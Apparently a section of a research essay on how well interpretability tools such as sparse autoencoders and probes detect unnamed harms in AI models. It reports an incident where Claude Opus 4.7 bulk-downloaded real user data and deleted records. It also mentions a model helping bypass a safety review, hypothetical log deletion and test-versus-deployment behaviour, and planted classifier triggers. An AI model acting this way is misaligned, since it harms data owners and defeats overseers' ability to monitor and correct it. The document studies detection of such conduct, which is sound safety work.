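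Like a deception probe, the mismatch test also misses harm that involves no false statement. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed without checking that the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its writing seems to have matched its internal representations, so it would have passed the test during the attack.

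### Discovering concepts that nobody named

A sparse autoencoder does not need a concept to be named in advance, so it seems well suited to finding unspecified threats. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. They note that autoencoders have disappointed on tasks where the concept is known from the start. In one evaluation of 113 such tasks, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than classifiers using the model's own activations. In another evaluation, asking a model to discuss a concept worked better than steering it with a feature.

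Peng and colleagues expected this, because an autoencoder's approximation of an activation contains less information than the original. They think autoencoders are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For example, a researcher might ask which themes make people click on a headline.

They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing whether it attracts readers. This sense of "unknown" fits a new kind of harm that people would recognize once they saw it, but it doesn't help with a distinction for which people have no concept.

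Most of their examples also depend on something known that picks out the relevant features:

| Question | What picks out the relevant features |
|---|---|
| Which themes attract readers to a headline? | Reader engagement, such as clicks |
| What distinguishes partisan speeches in Congress? | A measure of partisanship |
| Which answers do human raters prefer? | The raters' choices |
| How do two versions of a model differ? | Which version wrote each text |
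| How does a model plan a rhyme? | Activity while it writes the poem |

Without a known outcome or task, an autoencoder returns a long list of features with no indication of which to read first. But the outcome doesn't have to measure harm. In the study of human raters, the researchers ranked features by how well they predicted the raters' choices. When they read the results, they saw that raters often preferred toxic answers, which could teach a model to produce them. Ranking features by an ordinary outcome can therefore reveal a harm that nobody had specified, as long as the outcome and the harm are related.

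For safety, Peng and colleagues suggest asking, "What undesirable behaviors do LLMs exhibit?" This question lacks an outcome to rank features against, because someone would first have to say which behaviours were undesirable. User complaints might serve as that outcome, since people can complain about things that no researcher thought to list. But complaints wouldn't cover harms that users didn't notice, such as a security hole in code that otherwise worked.

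Peng and colleagues also note that researchers can check a concept directly once they have found it. If a feature suggests that raters prefer toxic answers, someone can label a sample of answers for toxicity and test the claim without the autoencoder. An unreliable feature therefore does less damage in discovery than in a monitor that relies on it every day.

### Structures that can be found without being understood

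Pierucci and colleagues call an internal distinction with no adequate human counterpart a xeno-representation. They propose looking for structures that meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the structure reliably across a range of contexts.
- Changing it has a reproducible effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

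Their argument that such structures are possible starts by counting the ways to divide a model's internal states into two groups. A model with N possible states has 2^N such divisions. Ten on-off numbers have 1,024 possible states and therefore 2^1024 divisions, which is roughly a 2 followed by 308 zeros. People could never describe more than a tiny fraction of them.

However, almost all of those divisions are arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect a model to use them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that experiments must determine whether trained models use any indescribable distinctions. They don't report finding one. Their point about research methods is more persuasive. Probes start from human labels, and researchers often judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can name the results, so it wouldn't be surprising if such methods found mostly familiar concepts,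 whatever else the models contained.

A structure can meet all three conditions and be harmless. One imagined example makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a letter. Ordinary features that nobody has described well yet will also meet the third condition, as would the feature for informal French when its label was still about technology. In the invented dictionary of a million features with 20 dangerous ones, suppose that 5% of features had a clear effect and were hard to describe. Flagging all 50,000 would give a precision of 0.04%, even if they included all 20 dangerous features. Removing them all as a precaution could badly damage the model.

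A causal effect can justify an alarm if it changes something people care about. Suppose strengthening an unnamed direction makes an agent delete its activity logs. A safety team could reasonably block that direction without knowing what it represents, just as doctors can withdraw a drug that causes liver damage before anyone understands how. Wang and colleagues similarly confirmed that certain features made GPT-4o malicious before working out what those features were.

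In both cases, someone judged the effect by a human standard. Pierucci and colleagues say that researchers don't need to be familiar with the effect either, as long as they can measure it consistently. Consistent measurement is enough for a scientific finding, but it isn't a reason to call the finding dangerous.

A broad rule could sometimes help researchers recognize a threat that nobody specified. For example, a model should probably treat a request the same way in a test as in real use. An internal structure that made its behaviour differ between the two would deserve investigation, even if neither behaviour looked harmful. Researchers could apply this rule without having a concept for the structure, but they would need a reliable way to compare test conditions with real ones.

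### How often tools have found unknown faults

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports "comparatively few cases" of interpretability tools finding previously unknown bugs. It attributes this partly to the tools' reliance on datasets. If a model fails only on pictures that contain a fork, a tool that studies its responses to pictures without forks can't reveal the fault.

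Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults in an image classifier and tested nine tools that generate pictures from the model itself. One fault made the classifier label any image containing a fork as a cicada. People looked at the generated pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They chose correctly 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine together. None of the tools worked reliably when the trigger was a texture, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. These results may overstate how well the tools would work in practice, since Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones.

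Hodoscope has since revealed the flaw in Commit0, and CHIVE has found the model that helped to bypass a safety review, but both systems study what models do and write, not their activations. Among tools that read internals, the clearest success is the natural language autoencoder that led researchers to faulty training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. People had already noticed the replies, so the tool helped researchers explain them, not discover them.

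It may not have been needed even for that. *Would this change your answer?* tested this case and three others from the same work. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause, then asked two older Claude models for five possible explanations, ten times each. For the Russian replies, the right cause was among the first three suggestions in all ten of one model's attempts and in six of the other's. For the other three behaviours, it was among the first three at least eight times out of ten. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which could have helped the models. They also acknowledge that explaining a strange behaviour is a different task from noticing one among many transcripts.

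Their main experiment tested whether tools that read activations help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread it in only one. An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour. The agent had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Over 1,294 predictions, none of the tools made a detectable difference. Changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 as the researchers varied how much the agent could use each tool.

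The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the detail that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. The researchers contrast this with planted behaviours, which often put something into the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. An investigator can then look for whatever seems out of place, but nothing seems out of place when the cause is an ordinary detail of the prompt, like the name of a parameter. A hidden goal that arose naturally might leave a more conspicuous trace than a coding mistake, but the experiment included no known example of such a goal.
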